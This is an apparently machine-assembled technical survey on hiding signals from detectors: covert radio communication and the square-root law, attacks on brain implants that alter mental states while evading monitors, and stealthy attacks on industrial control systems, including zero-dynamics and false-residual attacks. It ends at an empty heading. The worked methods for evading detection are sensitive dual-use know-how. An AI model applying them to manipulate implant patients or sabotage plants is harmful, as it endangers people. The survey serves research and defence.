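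Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved that √(εn) nats is the exact limit for long records when the observer and the receiver have the same reception, so a better-designed signal could not carry more. Among all signals of a given power, a Gaussian one both carries the most information and causes the least divergence, so the sender does not have to choose between them.

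If the observer and the receiver have different noise levels, the limit is √(εn) multiplied by the ratio of the observer's noise variance to the receiver's. The sender therefore needs to know something about the observer's equipment. Bash and colleagues suggest assuming that the observer's noise is the thermal noise of the best equipment available.

The shared secret can be far longer than the message. One of Bash and colleagues' schemes uses one secret bit per sample, so a transmission of 10,000 samples needs 10,000 secret bits to hide a message of at most about 20 bits. Without a secret, an observer with reception as good as the receiver's could decode the message too.

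### Why a constant signal fails

Suppose the sender instead keeps the signal at 1% of the noise power. The best test for this signal compares the total received energy with a threshold. With 10,000 samples, the signal raises the total by 0.7 standard deviations, and the observer is correct about 64% of the time. With 1,000,000 samples, it raises the total by 7 standard deviations, and the observer is almost always correct. Bash and colleagues used the same test to prove that the observer's error rate tends to zero if the signal's power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

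Repeating a safe message has the same effect. A sender who uses the 14-nat scheme a hundred times, with a fresh codebook each time, delivers 1,414 nats, but the divergence adds up to 2 nats. An observer who pools all the recordings is then right 84% of the time.

The same reasoning applies outside radio. If an attack changes the distribution of each observation by a fixed amount, and the observations are independent, a defender who can pool them all will eventually detect the attack. A budget per time step, such as the one Bai and colleagues use, therefore only delays detection.

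An observer can detect a signal even when its divergence per symbol tends to zero. According to *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Cachin also proposed calling a long sequence perfectly secure if its divergence per symbol tends to zero as the sequence grows. A radio signal with u = n^(−1/4) meets this condition, but at 1,000,000 samples its total divergence is about 245 nats, and the observer is almost certain to detect it.

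The square-root law assumes that the observer knows the noise distribution and the time window, and that the noise samples are independent. Relaxing these assumptions can let the sender hide much more.

### Uncertainty about the noise level

An observer who does not know the normal noise level cannot tell a weak signal from slightly louder noise. Suppose the noise power is constant within a recording but equally likely to lie anywhere between 95% and 105% of its average. Adding a signal with 1% of the average noise power shifts the range of total power to 96% to 106%. The two ranges overlap by nine tenths, so the total variation distance is at most 0.1 however long the recording is. The best observer is still right at most 55% of the time, as before, but the sender can now send about 5,000 nats in 1,000,000 samples instead of 141.

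The message length now grows in proportion to n, which means the rate is positive. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds a positive rate for several models of the uncertainty. It also finds that the rate falls to zero as the permitted probability of detection does. In the example, halving the permitted total variation distance halves the signal's power.

This advantage can disappear if the observer has other recordings. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier result in which the observer can measure the noise during quiet periods. If the noise level then stays the same, the square-root law applies again.

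Sobers and colleagues therefore added a friendly jammer, a transmitter that emits noise and changes its power at random from one time slot to the next. The observer then cannot use quiet slots to learn the noise level in the slot being tested. The jammer does not know whether or when the sender transmits, while the observer knows the statistics of both. They proved that the sender can still use a constant power, and so hide a message whose length is proportional to n, against any test the observer might choose. They extended the result to channels whose strength varies within a message, where a simple energy test is no longer optimal.

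But the sender can exploit this uncertainty only a limited number of times. In the example above, noise alone never raises the total power above 105%, but the total exceeds that level in about a tenth of the slots in which the sender transmits. If the noise level varies independently between slots, a sender who transmits in 50 of them has a 0.5% chance of never exceeding 105%.

Noise of constant power also lets the sender hide a longer message, but the limit still grows as √n. In *Covert Wireless Communication with Artificial Noise Generation* (2017), friendly devices are scattered at random with density m, and the one nearest the observer emits noise. The limit on the hidden message's length is of order m^(γ/2)·√n, up to a maximum of order n, where γ describes how quickly radio power falls with distance. If γ = 4, doubling the density quadruples the limit, because the nearest device is typically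 closer to the observer and its noise arrives with four times the power.

A background signal provides cover only if the observer cannot subtract it completely. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, studied a sender who hides beneath a public transmission. The observer knows the public signal's format and timing, and subtracts the best available estimate of it. The sender is then hidden only by the noise in the observer's receiver and the error in the subtraction. If these two have equal variances, the sender can hide twice as much as under a perfect subtraction, however strong the public signal was. If their combined variance changes over time in a way that both sides know, the sender does best to make the hidden signal's power proportional to the square of that variance.

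### An unknown time of transmission

The observer may know the noise level but not when the sender will transmit. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, divide the time into T slots of n samples each, and the sender secretly picks one to transmit in. The limit on the hidden message's length then rises from order √n to order √(n log T), or at most order n.

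The observer has to watch for the loudest slot, and some slots are loud by chance. With 1,000 quiet slots of 10,000 samples each, the loudest typically has about 4.6% more power than average. A threshold low enough to catch a 1% increase would raise a false alarm almost every time.

Hiding the slot among 1,000 divides the χ² divergence by 1,000, and total variation is at most half the square root of χ². If the signal has 2.7% of the noise power, the best observer is then right at most 55% of the time. The signal carries about 134 nats, compared with about 14 under the KL budget when the slot is known. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 slots raises the limit by a factor of only about √2. The receiver does not need to know the slot in advance unless T grows exponentially with n.

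### Exact imitation of the baseline

A sender who can reproduce the baseline distribution exactly causes no divergence, so the observer never accumulates evidence. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a transmitter can send +1, send −1 or stay off. The receiver and observer each see +1 or −1, with equal probability when the transmitter is off. If the sender uses +1 and −1 equally often, the output looks the same as when the transmitter is off. If the channel flips one symbol in ten, the sender can hide 0.53 bits per symbol, as much as the channel could carry without secrecy.

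In the Gaussian model, a sender cannot transmit without changing the distribution of the signal the observer receives, because any independent signal adds to the variance. Sobers and colleagues note that a jammer who coordinates with the sender can offset this increase by reducing the jamming power while the sender transmits. The sender could also transmit meaningless noise whenever there is no message, so that the observer learns that the transmitter is on but not whether it is sending a message. Wang and colleagues exclude this option because many senders have to switch off when idle.

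Steganography offers more opportunities for imitation, since the sender often chooses the cover. If eight photographs are equally likely to be sent, the sender can use three encrypted bits to choose one without changing the distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extends this idea to sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the entropy of the source, the most any system can achieve. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, the best exact imitation of a known cover distribution pairs encrypted messages with covers so that both keep their original distributions and the pairing has as little randomness as possible.

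### Sensing and learned signals

Some transmitters use one signal both to send a message and to probe their surroundings, as radar does. Wang, Chang and Bloch, in *Covert Joint Communication and Sensing under Variational Distance Constraint*, studied a sender with one idle symbol and one active symbol. The length of the message is proportional to √n, and the probability of a sensing error falls exponentially in √n. The two aims do not conflict, because both depend only on how many active symbols the sender can send while staying covert. If the sender can choose among several different active symbols, there is a trade-off between communication and sensing.

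They also cite earlier work showing that capping total variation instead of KL divergence allows a message 25% longer. Suppose the χ² divergence between the outputs of the active and idle symbols is 1. Over 10,000 symbols, capping KL divergence at 0.02 nats allows about 20 active symbols. Total variation is then about 0.08, below the upper bound of 0.1 given by Pinsker's inequality. Capping total variation directly at 0.1 allows about 25 active symbols.

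A radar can also act as the friendly jammer. *Sensing Aided Covert Communications* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2023) simulates a radar that tracks an airborne observer, predicts its position and directs interference at it while a base station transmits. The design makes the transmission undetectable if the signal paths to the observer are fully predictable. If reflections make those paths uncertain, it uses a bound on KL divergence instead.

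*Stealth Signals* (Ali, Piran and Arslan, 2025) trained a neural network to generate signals hidden from three to five simulated observers, each with its own reception. It used a generative adversarial network with one discriminator per observer, which in effect minimises the receiver's decoding error plus a weighted sum of Jensen–Shannon divergences. The ranges below run from three observers to five, except in the last column, where the higher figure is for three.

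| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cases where every observer's detection rate was at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator per observer | 6–8% | 5–7% | 87–92% |
| One discriminator for an average observer | 9–13% | 7–9% | 72–85% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 15–22% | 10–15% | 50–65% |

The detection rates are low partly because the observers seldom raise an alarm. The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is more informative. It is one percentage point for the new method and five to seven for added noise. A trained discriminator gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so a better observer might still detect these signals.

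The simulated observers also work separately. Under the Gaussian model, if five observers receive the same signal equally well and combine their recordings, the signal-to-noise ratio is five times as high. The divergence is about 25 times that of a single observer, so the sender can hide only a fifth as much within the same budget.

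## Brain implants: altering a mental state under a divergence penalty

An attacker who took control of a brain implant might hide a signal within the natural variation of neural activity, much as a radio sender hides a message in the noise at an observer's receiver. Some implants stimulate the brain as well as record from it, so the attacker could try to change a patient's mental state while the recordings still looked ordinary.

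Bagley and Petritsch (2024, last revised January 2025) formulated this problem with a Jensen–Shannon penalty in *A Mathematical Framework for the Problem of Security for Cognition in Neurotechnology*. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments on attack or detection. The empirical evidence comes from brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that translate brain activity into commands or diagnoses. Almost all of it concerns false recordings, which mislead the computer without changing the brain.

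### The attacker's objective

Bagley and Petritsch distinguish readout attacks, which infer a person's mental state against their will, from alteration attacks, which change it. They expect alteration to be harder to prevent because a crude attack needs little understanding of how the brain represents thoughts. If so, defenders would have to rely on detection.

Let Q be the baseline distribution of neural activity. The attacker adds a signal s, and Q + s denotes the attacked distribution. A model F converts a distribution of neural activity into a distribution of cognitive states, such as beliefs or preferences. The attacker has a target distribution of cognitive states, B, and a score Y for how close another distribution is to B. The best signal solves

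maximise Y(F(Q + s), B) − λ · JSD(Q, Q + s).

The penalty also limits the signal's effect on cognition. If cognition depends on neural activity in the same way with and without the signal, then by the data-processing inequality, the signal cannot cause a larger JSD in cognitive states than in neural activity. A JSD of 0.01 bits corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.12, so the signal can change the probability of any mental state, or of any answer the person might give, by at most 12 percentage points. To make an unlikely choice almost certain, the attacker has to cause a neural change that a good monitor would detect.

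This limit holds only if Q covers all the neural activity that matters. An implant records a small part of the brain, so a signal may change unrecorded activity, and therefore behaviour, far more than it changes the recordings.

### A linear-Gaussian example

A simplified version of the problem has a short solution. Suppose the neural activity x is a list of measurements with a Gaussian baseline distribution. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The signal shifts their averages by δ, and the effect is cᵀδ, where c gives the influence of each measurement on the mental state. The KL divergence of this shift is ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ nats, and for small shifts the JSD is about a quarter of that. The attacker therefore maximises

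cᵀδ − (λ/8) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = (λ/4)Σ⁻¹δ, so the best shift is

δ = (4/λ) Σc.

Its effect is 4cᵀΣc/λ and its JSD is 2cᵀΣc/λ². Eliminating λ gives

effect = √(8 · JSD · cᵀΣc).

As with the biased coin, the effect grows as the square root of the detectability budget. cᵀΣc is the normal variance of cᵀx, the feature the attacker wants to change. The effect is √(8 · JSD) standard deviations of that feature. A JSD of 0.01 nats therefore allows a shift of 0.28 standard deviations, and the best monitor is right 56% of the time from one observation.

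The factor Σ in the best shift means that the attacker puts more of the signal into measurements with large natural variation, where it is harder to detect. Suppose two independent measurements influence the mental state equally, but one has a variance of 9 and the other a variance of 1. The attacker then shifts the first nine times as far as the second. For the same JSD, this has 1.67 times the effect of shifting both equally.

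Correlations between measurements also affect the attack. If two measurements with equal variances have a correlation of 0.9 and only the first affects the mental state, the attacker still shifts the second by 0.9 times as much as the first. Shifting only the first would break the usual relationship between them and produce 5.3 times the JSD.

A defender can make an attack easier to detect by accounting for some of the natural variation. If sleep and medication records explain three quarters of the variance of cᵀx, an attacker can achieve only half the effect at the same JSD.

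The solution applies only to small shifts. For large shifts, the JSD penalty reaches its maximum, so an effect that could grow without limit would eventually outweigh it. Bagley and Petritsch avoid this by using a normalised score Y. If Y runs from 0 to 1 and λ is greater than 1 per bit, an attack that a monitor is certain to detect is never better than doing nothing.

### Protective noise

A defender against readout faces a similar trade-off to the attacker's, with the roles reversed. The defender adds noise to neural activity to make the attacker's model produce wrong outputs. The defender's objective rewards obstructing the readout and penalises divergence between the person's cognitive states with and without the noise.

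Bagley and Petritsch define two kinds of protective noise. Model-optimal noise targets a known class of attackers' models. If those models use only five variables, for example, the noise can leave the others unchanged. Information-optimal noise is not tailored to any particular model, which gives broader protection but may disturb cognition more.

Noise added to the brain can protect a thought only to the extent that the attacker's model, F, is wrong. If F described the link between neural activity and cognition perfectly, any noise that changed its predictions would also change the person's thoughts.

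The alternative is to add noise to the recording instead of the brain. At least one formal protocol obscures a device's output this way, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review of BCI security by Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026). This method does not disturb cognition, but Bagley and Petritsch point out that it fails if the attacker has compromised the hardware or can pick up the signals by another route.

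They conjecture that guaranteeing protection against readout may require altering cognition to some degree, and that guaranteeing protection against alteration may require some readout. If so, a patient cannot reliably monitor for alteration attacks without giving up some mental privacy. Bagley, Rose and colleagues warn that such a monitor could itself violate privacy and become a target for attackers.

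### Quantum probability and quantum JSD

The penalty on disturbed cognition uses the quantum Jensen–Shannon divergence because Bagley and Petritsch describe mental states with quantum probability. This approach, known as quantum cognition, makes no claim about the physics of the brain, and Bagley and Khoshnan (2025) stress in *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics* that its only link with quantum mechanics is mathematical.

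In this model a mental state is a vector of length 1, and each possible answer to a question corresponds to a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the state's projection onto that direction, and giving the answer moves the state to that direction. The order of two questions can therefore change the answers, as it does in psychological experiments. Bagley and Khoshnan argue that quantum probability resolves paradoxes in classical probability models of cognition. Order effects alone do not show that a quantum model is needed, because a classical model can also produce them if each answer changes the state.

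A density matrix ρ represents a mental state, or a mixture of possible states. Its entropy is S(ρ) = −Tr(ρ log ρ), which is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues. The quantum JSD of two density matrices is

QJSD(ρ, σ) = S(½ρ + ½σ) − ½S(ρ) − ½S(σ).

The quantum JSD equals the ordinary JSD when both density matrices are diagonal in the same basis, and it never exceeds 1 bit. Suppose one person is certain to answer yes to a question, while another is in a state halfway between yes and no. The quantum JSD of their states is 0.60 bits. The answers to that question have a JSD of only 0.31 bits, and even the best possible question gives only 0.40 bits.

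No test can produce results with a JSD greater than the quantum JSD of the underlying states. A defender who keeps the quantum JSD small therefore limits how much any psychological test could reveal about the disturbance. The attacker's objective uses the ordinary JSD because the monitor in that case observes neural activity.

### Problems with the framework

Bagley and Petritsch also define an attack on how mental states change over time. The target is a set of dynamics Φ, and H is a set of possible models G. As printed, the attacker chooses the signal that maximises

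min over G in H of ½E‖G(Q + s) − Φ‖ − λ · JSD(Q, Q + s).

The first term is the distance from the target, so a literal solution would move the person's dynamics as far from Φ as the penalty allowed. The accompanying text says that this term describes how closely the attacker approaches the desired effect, so the sign appears to be a mistake. A consistent version would minimise

max over G in H of ½E‖G(Q + s) − Φ‖ + λ · JSD(Q, Q + s),

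which brings the dynamics close to the target even under the least favourable model.

The penalty is also named inconsistently. The definitions use JSD, but the discussion calls it the J-divergence, which usually means the sum of the two KL divergences. For small changes, that sum is about eight times the JSD, and it has no upper limit.

More seriously, the attacker needs a good model F. Suppose the attacker in the linear example uses estimated weights ĉ instead of the true weights c. The effect is then multiplied by r, the correlation between ĉᵀx and cᵀx in normal activity. If r is 0.5, the attacker gets half the effect and needs four times the JSD to get the full effect. Even a high correlation can mislead the attacker, because activity that accompanies a mental state in recordings does not necessarily cause it.

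Bagley and Petritsch suggest that attackers could train a model on a large population and then refine it for similar people or for one individual. They also argue that measurements of many cognitive variables remain informative despite noise, because random states in a space of many dimensions are almost always far apart. They exaggerate this effect when they calculate a 0.4% chance that two random states with N = 100 lie within 95% of the maximum distance. Their formula omits a factor of N − 1, and the correct figure for states with 100 dimensions is 39%. Their general argument still holds, because a full description of 100 two-valued variables needs 2^100 dimensions, where close pairs are extremely rare. However, the argument shows only that mental states may differ greatly from one another, not that neural recordings can identify them.

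The accuracy of current decoders suggests how imperfect F might be. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) tested decoders built on large models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The table shows their accuracy before any attack, averaged over the possible answers.

| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Tested on new people | Tested on people in the training data |
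|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four movements a person imagines | 25% | 41–58% | 50–70% |
| Which of three types of emotion a person feels | 33% | 46–55% | 50–87% |

Refining a model for an individual often helps, as Bagley and Petritsch expected. But the decoders only sort recordings into a few broad categories, while the framework needs a model that predicts how a new signal would change a person's state. Bagley and Khoshnan left the problem of inferring such effects from data to later work.

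### Attacks on brain–computer interfaces

In most experiments, researchers tamper with the input to a decoder. The survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) describes one in which tiny changes to recordings shifted a computer's estimate of a driver's drowsiness by at least a fixed amount, without changing how drowsy the driver was. Such an attack could still cause harm if a vehicle or wheelchair acted on the estimate.

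Cong and colleagues studied attackers who could not see or query a decoder but had a small set of labelled recordings and the public model the decoder was built on. Across 36 combinations of task, model and test method, the attack reduced accuracy by 22.9 percentage points on average. An earlier type of attack that ignored the decoder's task reduced it by 5.9 points, and random noise usually had little effect. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points when the decoder's developers had retrained the whole public model, and by 31.8 points when they had only added a simple classifier to it. When the attackers' labelled recordings came from a different data set, the average loss in one group of tests was 16.7 points.

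An attacker can therefore do damage with only an approximate model. But these attacks counted as successful if the decoder gave any wrong answer, which is easier than steering it towards a chosen one. They also limited how much each value in a recording could change, not the divergence from normal recordings.

An attacker may not need access to the software. Bagley and colleagues describe an experiment in which EEG equipment picked up radio signals and registered them as brain activity. The researchers disrupted a virtual keyboard, a drone controller and a meditation program. The meditation program is the closest of these to an alteration attack, because it shows users feedback on their brain activity, and false feedback might influence their mental state.

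EEG can also be used to identify people, in which case the attacker wants the system to accept a false recording as genuine. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, developed attacks that learn to fool such a system by altering stolen recordings, without knowing how it works. In tests on six public data sets, a system's vulnerability varied considerably with the method it used to turn EEG into a signature.

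### Detecting false recordings

Chen and Wu (2022) describe their paper, *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, as the first study of how to detect these attacks. They tested three detectors on two EEG data sets and three classifiers. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, the attacks reduced classifier accuracy from 44–68% to less than 1%. When the attacker used a substitute model, accuracy fell to 8–60%.

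The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

| Attack | AUC of the best detector in each test |
|---|---|
| Full access, following the classifier's gradient | 77–99.8% |
| Full access, searching for the smallest effective change | 72–92% |
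| Substitute model | 57–87% |

The attacks through a substitute model were harder to detect partly because they were weaker. The tests also included altered recordings that had failed to fool the classifier.

The size of a change did not fully predict how detectable it was. In one test, the smallest effective changes had an average total length of 0.39 standard deviations. If EEG readings were independent Gaussian noise and the attack always added the same pattern of that length, no detector could have an AUC above 61%. The best detector in the test reached 72%. The attack ignored the natural covariance of EEG and tailored its pattern to each recording, and either could have made the changes easier to detect than their size suggests.

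Detectors also performed poorly on attacks they had not been trained on. On one data set, a detector trained on a gradient attack had an AUC of 23–31% against the attack that searched for the smallest change, which means it usually rated attacked recordings as more normal than genuine ones. When trained on that attack, it had scored 70–77%. None of the attacks in the study was designed to evade the detectors, so the results do not show how well these detectors would perform against the attacker in Bagley and Petritsch's framework, who designs the signal to avoid detection.

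Other defences try to make the decoder harder to fool. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, found that a small neural network they designed classified attacked EEG recordings more accurately than three established networks. *SAFE* (2026) reviews earlier work on adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. In one study, adversarial training on aligned EEG data improved accuracy on both normal and attacked recordings. Another study combined adversarial training with detection, which made BCIs more robust against attackers without inside knowledge. Chen and Wu also recommend combining detectors with robust decoders, since detectors are better at catching large changes and robust decoders at tolerating small ones.

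Both methods assume the defender knows the baseline, but EEG signals change with time of day, medication, disease and the condition of the electrodes. Bagley and colleagues warn that a defender may mistake a slow attack for this natural drift, and say that existing drift detectors cannot tell the two apart. Suppose a defender updates the baseline every week, and an attacker shifts a measurement by 0.1 standard deviations a week. Each week's change looks like ordinary drift, but after 30 weeks the shift is 3 standard deviations. A monitor that had kept the original baseline could then tell a shifted reading from an unshifted one 93% of the time, although it would still have to rule out a natural cause.

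## Feedback control: the most damage possible at a given detectability

The baseline for brain recordings drifts, and nobody can specify it exactly. Engineers who run an industrial process, however, often have a mathematical model that gives them a precise baseline distribution. For linear processes with Gaussian noise, Bai and colleagues used such a model to calculate the most damage an attacker can do at each level of detectability.

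### The process and its residuals

The process has a state x, which might consist of temperatures and pressures. At each time step k, a controller sends a command u and receives a measurement y:

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, y_k = C x_k + v_k.

The matrices A, B and C describe the process, and w and v are independent Gaussian noise. The controller cannot see the state, so it estimates it with a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement and uses the error to correct its estimate x̂:

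x̂_{k+1} = A x̂_k + B u_k + K(y_k − C x̂_k).

The residual is the error z_k = y_k − C x̂_k. The gain K minimises the mean squared error of the estimate. Without an attack, once the filter has settled, the residuals are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and a fixed covariance Σ. Past residuals don't help predict the next one because the filter has already used the information in them.

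The attacker replaces the command u with another, while the filter goes on assuming u. Bai and colleagues let the monitor apply any test to the measurements. They call an attack ε-stealthy if it limits, to a rate set by ε, how fast the false-alarm rate can fall while the monitor still catches attacks. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, every ε-stealthy attack has a KL divergence D(attacked‖baseline) of at most ε per step in the long run. The converse holds if the attacked measurements are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long record match averages over many records.

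Other researchers call an attack stealthy if it avoids setting off one specific alarm. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists six such alarms. The chi-squared alarm, for example, goes off when the squared residual is too large relative to its normal variance. An attacker who controlled a sensor could hold every residual at half a standard deviation and never trigger this alarm, but two identical residuals in a row would reveal the attack.

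### Two signs of an attack

A monitor that knows the commands can calculate the residuals from the measurements and vice versa, so both records have the same divergence. Bai and colleagues split the divergence per step into two parts, averaged over time:

I(past residuals; current residual) + D(current residual under attack‖normal residual).

The first part is the mutual information between successive residuals, which is positive if earlier residuals help predict later ones. The second is the change in the distribution of a single residual.

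Suppose an attack leaves each residual's Gaussian distribution unchanged but gives it a correlation of 0.5 with the previous residual, and no further dependence on earlier ones. The second part, which measures the change in each residual's own distribution, is then zero, so a chi-squared alarm that checks one residual at a time goes off as often as it would without an attack. But the first part, which measures dependence on the past, is −½ ln(1 − 0.5²), or 0.14 nats per step. Nearly doubling the variance of independent residuals would give the monitor the same amount of evidence.

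### The bound on damage

Bai and colleagues measure damage by the mean squared error in the filter's predicted measurements, weighted by the inverse of the normal residual covariance. For a process with N outputs, an ε-stealthy attack can add at most

N · [δ̄(ε/N) − 1]

to this error, where δ̄(x) is the solution, no smaller than 1, of

δ̄(x) = 2x + 1 + log δ̄(x).

Suppose the system has one output and the attack multiplies the average squared residual by α. Of all sequences with that average, independent Gaussian residuals have the highest entropy and therefore the smallest divergence from the baseline, ½(α − 1 − ln α) nats per step. Setting this divergence equal to ε gives α = 2ε + 1 + ln α, so α can be at most δ̄(ε). Each residual is the sum of the prediction error and independent sensor noise. An attacker who controls only the commands cannot change the sensor noise, so the whole increase,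 α − 1, is added prediction error.

| Budget ε (nats per step), one output | δ̄(ε) | Largest added error | 2√ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 3.51 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 6.3 |

For small budgets the added error is about 2√ε, because α − 1 − ln α is close to (α − 1)²/2 when α is near 1. The square-root law for radio came from the same expression for the divergence, since the sender there also added Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise. For large budgets the logarithm is small relative to α, so each additional nat adds about 2 units of error.

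The curve is concave, so the budget and penalty forms of the problem have the same solutions. An attacker who maximises added error minus λ times the divergence chooses α = λ/(λ − 2) when λ is above 2. A λ of 4.6 corresponds to a budget of 0.1 nats. When λ is 2 or below, any increase in error outweighs the increase in penalty, so the attacker would increase the error without limit.

With four outputs and the same total budget of 0.1 nats, the largest added error, summed over the outputs, rises from 0.77 to 1.40, but the error per output falls to 0.35.

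Because ε is a budget per step, the attacker can keep the error at this level only until the accumulated evidence reveals the attack.

### When an attacker can reach the bound

The bound is exact if the process is right-invertible, meaning that every desired output sequence has an input sequence that produces it. This requires at least as many inputs as outputs. The attacker generates independent Gaussian noise with covariance [δ̄(ε/N) − 1]Σ, then uses an inverse model of the process to find the change in commands that adds this noise to the residuals. The sum of two independent, memoryless Gaussian sequences is also Gaussian and memoryless, so the residuals remain independent over time and their covariance is δ̄(ε/N) times its normal value, as the derivation requires.

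This attack uses no measurements and no knowledge of the current state. The attacker needs only a model of the process and its noise, and the nominal command u, because the false command replaces u and must still perform its control function. An attacker who could add to the command instead of replacing it would not need u. Bai and colleagues found that observing the state or the sensors cannot increase the maximum damage.

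An attacker with two inputs cannot shape three outputs independently, so the residuals may become correlated, which uses up part of the detectability budget. For such processes, Bai and colleagues designed an attack that makes the residuals as close to independent as possible, then scales the added noise to fit the budget. In a simulated process with five state variables, two inputs and three outputs, the attack's damage came fairly close to the bound.

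### Strict stealth and zero dynamics

Since δ̄(0) = 1, a strictly stealthy attacker adds no error. This follows almost directly from how Bai and colleagues measure error. If the residuals keep their normal covariance and the sensor noise is unchanged, the errors in the predicted measurements must keep their normal covariance too. But the state could still deviate from where it should be if the sensors do not reveal the deviation.

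Bai and colleagues rule out one way for this to happen by assuming that the process has no invariant zeros. An invariant zero is a growth factor q for which some input proportional to q^k moves the state while its effects on the output cancel. This hidden motion is called zero dynamics. According to *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024), a linear system has zero dynamics exactly when it has invariant zeros, and an attack that uses zero dynamics is disruptive if the zero is unstable. In discrete time, a zero is unstable if |q| > 1, which makes the hidden motion grow.

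For example, suppose a machine's state consists of its last two commands, and its sensor reads the latest command minus 1.1 times the previous one, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker adds 0.01 to one command, then adds 1.1 times the previous addition at each later step. The first addition shifts one reading by 0.01. After that, the additions cancel exactly in the sensor's readings. By the hundredth step the attacker is adding 125 to the command, but the divergence of the whole record is only 0.00005 nats, so the best monitor is right at most 50.3% of the time.

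The attacker could shrink even this small trace by starting with a smaller addition and waiting longer. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) proves more generally that, under certain conditions on the zero dynamics, an attacker can make the change in the residuals as small as desired while the estimation error grows without limit.

*Robust Optimal Network Topology Switching for Zero Dynamics Attacks* (2024) notes that zero dynamics attacks can work on systems that are both controllable and observable, so the usual checks on a control system do not rule them out. Observability guarantees that a defender can work out the state from the measurements when the inputs are known, but here the attacker has changed the inputs.

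Besides unstable zeros, an attacker can exploit a surplus of inputs over outputs. *Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (2015) points out that in such a system, one input can mask the effect of another. If two tanks have separate pumps but share a gauge that measures only their total contents, an attacker can fill one while draining the other. One tank overflows while the error in the predicted measurement, which Bai and colleagues' bound limits, stays at its normal level.

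The cancellation depends on the attacker having an accurate model of the machine. Suppose the attacker of the two-command machine believes the growth factor is 1.09 when it is actually 1.1. The two terms no longer cancel, and the difference grows with the attack. If sensor noise is the only noise, a monitor given the pattern to look for is right 72% of the time after 100 steps and over 99.9% of the time after 120. By the hundredth step, the attacker is adding about 51 to the command.

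A defender can create the same mismatch deliberately. If the defender changed the sensor's weighting from 1.1 to 1.2 at the hundredth step of the original attack, the reading would immediately shift by 11 standard deviations. Switching the connections in a network could similarly expose a hidden motion, if the attacker does not foresee the switch.

In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, which data they can read and which they can alter. A replay attack, at one extreme, plays back recorded measurements and needs no model of the system. In a covert attack, at the other extreme, the attacker changes the commands and removes the effects from the sensor readings, which requires full knowledge of the system. Anand and colleagues note that a covert attack is provably undetectable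 if the attacker knows the system exactly and can alter both commands and measurements.

### False reports to a remote estimator

The result that strict stealth does no damage also depends on unaltered sensor data. In remote estimation, a sensor runs its own Kalman filter and sends the residuals over a network to a distant estimator. An attacker who intercepts them can reverse the sign of every residual. The residuals are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, so reversing their signs leaves their distribution unchanged and the attack is strictly stealthy. But the estimator now corrects its estimate in the wrong direction every time. In the control problem, the residual contained the actual prediction error, so its variance showed how wrong the estimate was. Here the variance no longer shows this, because the residual is only a number reported over the network.

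Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, calculated the damage for a process with a single state and a single sensor. When A, C, K and the normal error variance P are numbers and the sensor noise has variance R, reversing every sign multiplies the error variance by

1 + 4A²K²(C²P + R) / [(1 − A²)P].

In their example A is 0.4, so the state keeps 40% of its value from one step to the next, and the error variance rises to 1.24 times its normal value. If A were 0.9 and the other properties of the process stayed the same, the error variance would rise to 8.3 times its normal value, because each wrong correction would persist for longer.

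An attacker with a positive detectability budget can do more damage. Liu and colleagues studied false residuals of the form z̃_k = T z̃_{k−1} + S z_k, where T determines how the previous false residual carries over and S scales the true residual. The best S is negative, as in the sign reversal, and the best T has the same sign as A. Unlike the best attack on commands, this attack makes the residuals correlated, because a run of false corrections in the same direction does more harm than the same corrections in random directions.

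By their formulas, when A = 0.9 and the budget is 0.1 nats per step, the best attack uses nearly two thirds of its budget on correlation and adds 29% more error than an attack that only reverses and enlarges each residual. When A = 0.4, the advantage is just 5%, because the effect of earlier corrections on the process fades quickly.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

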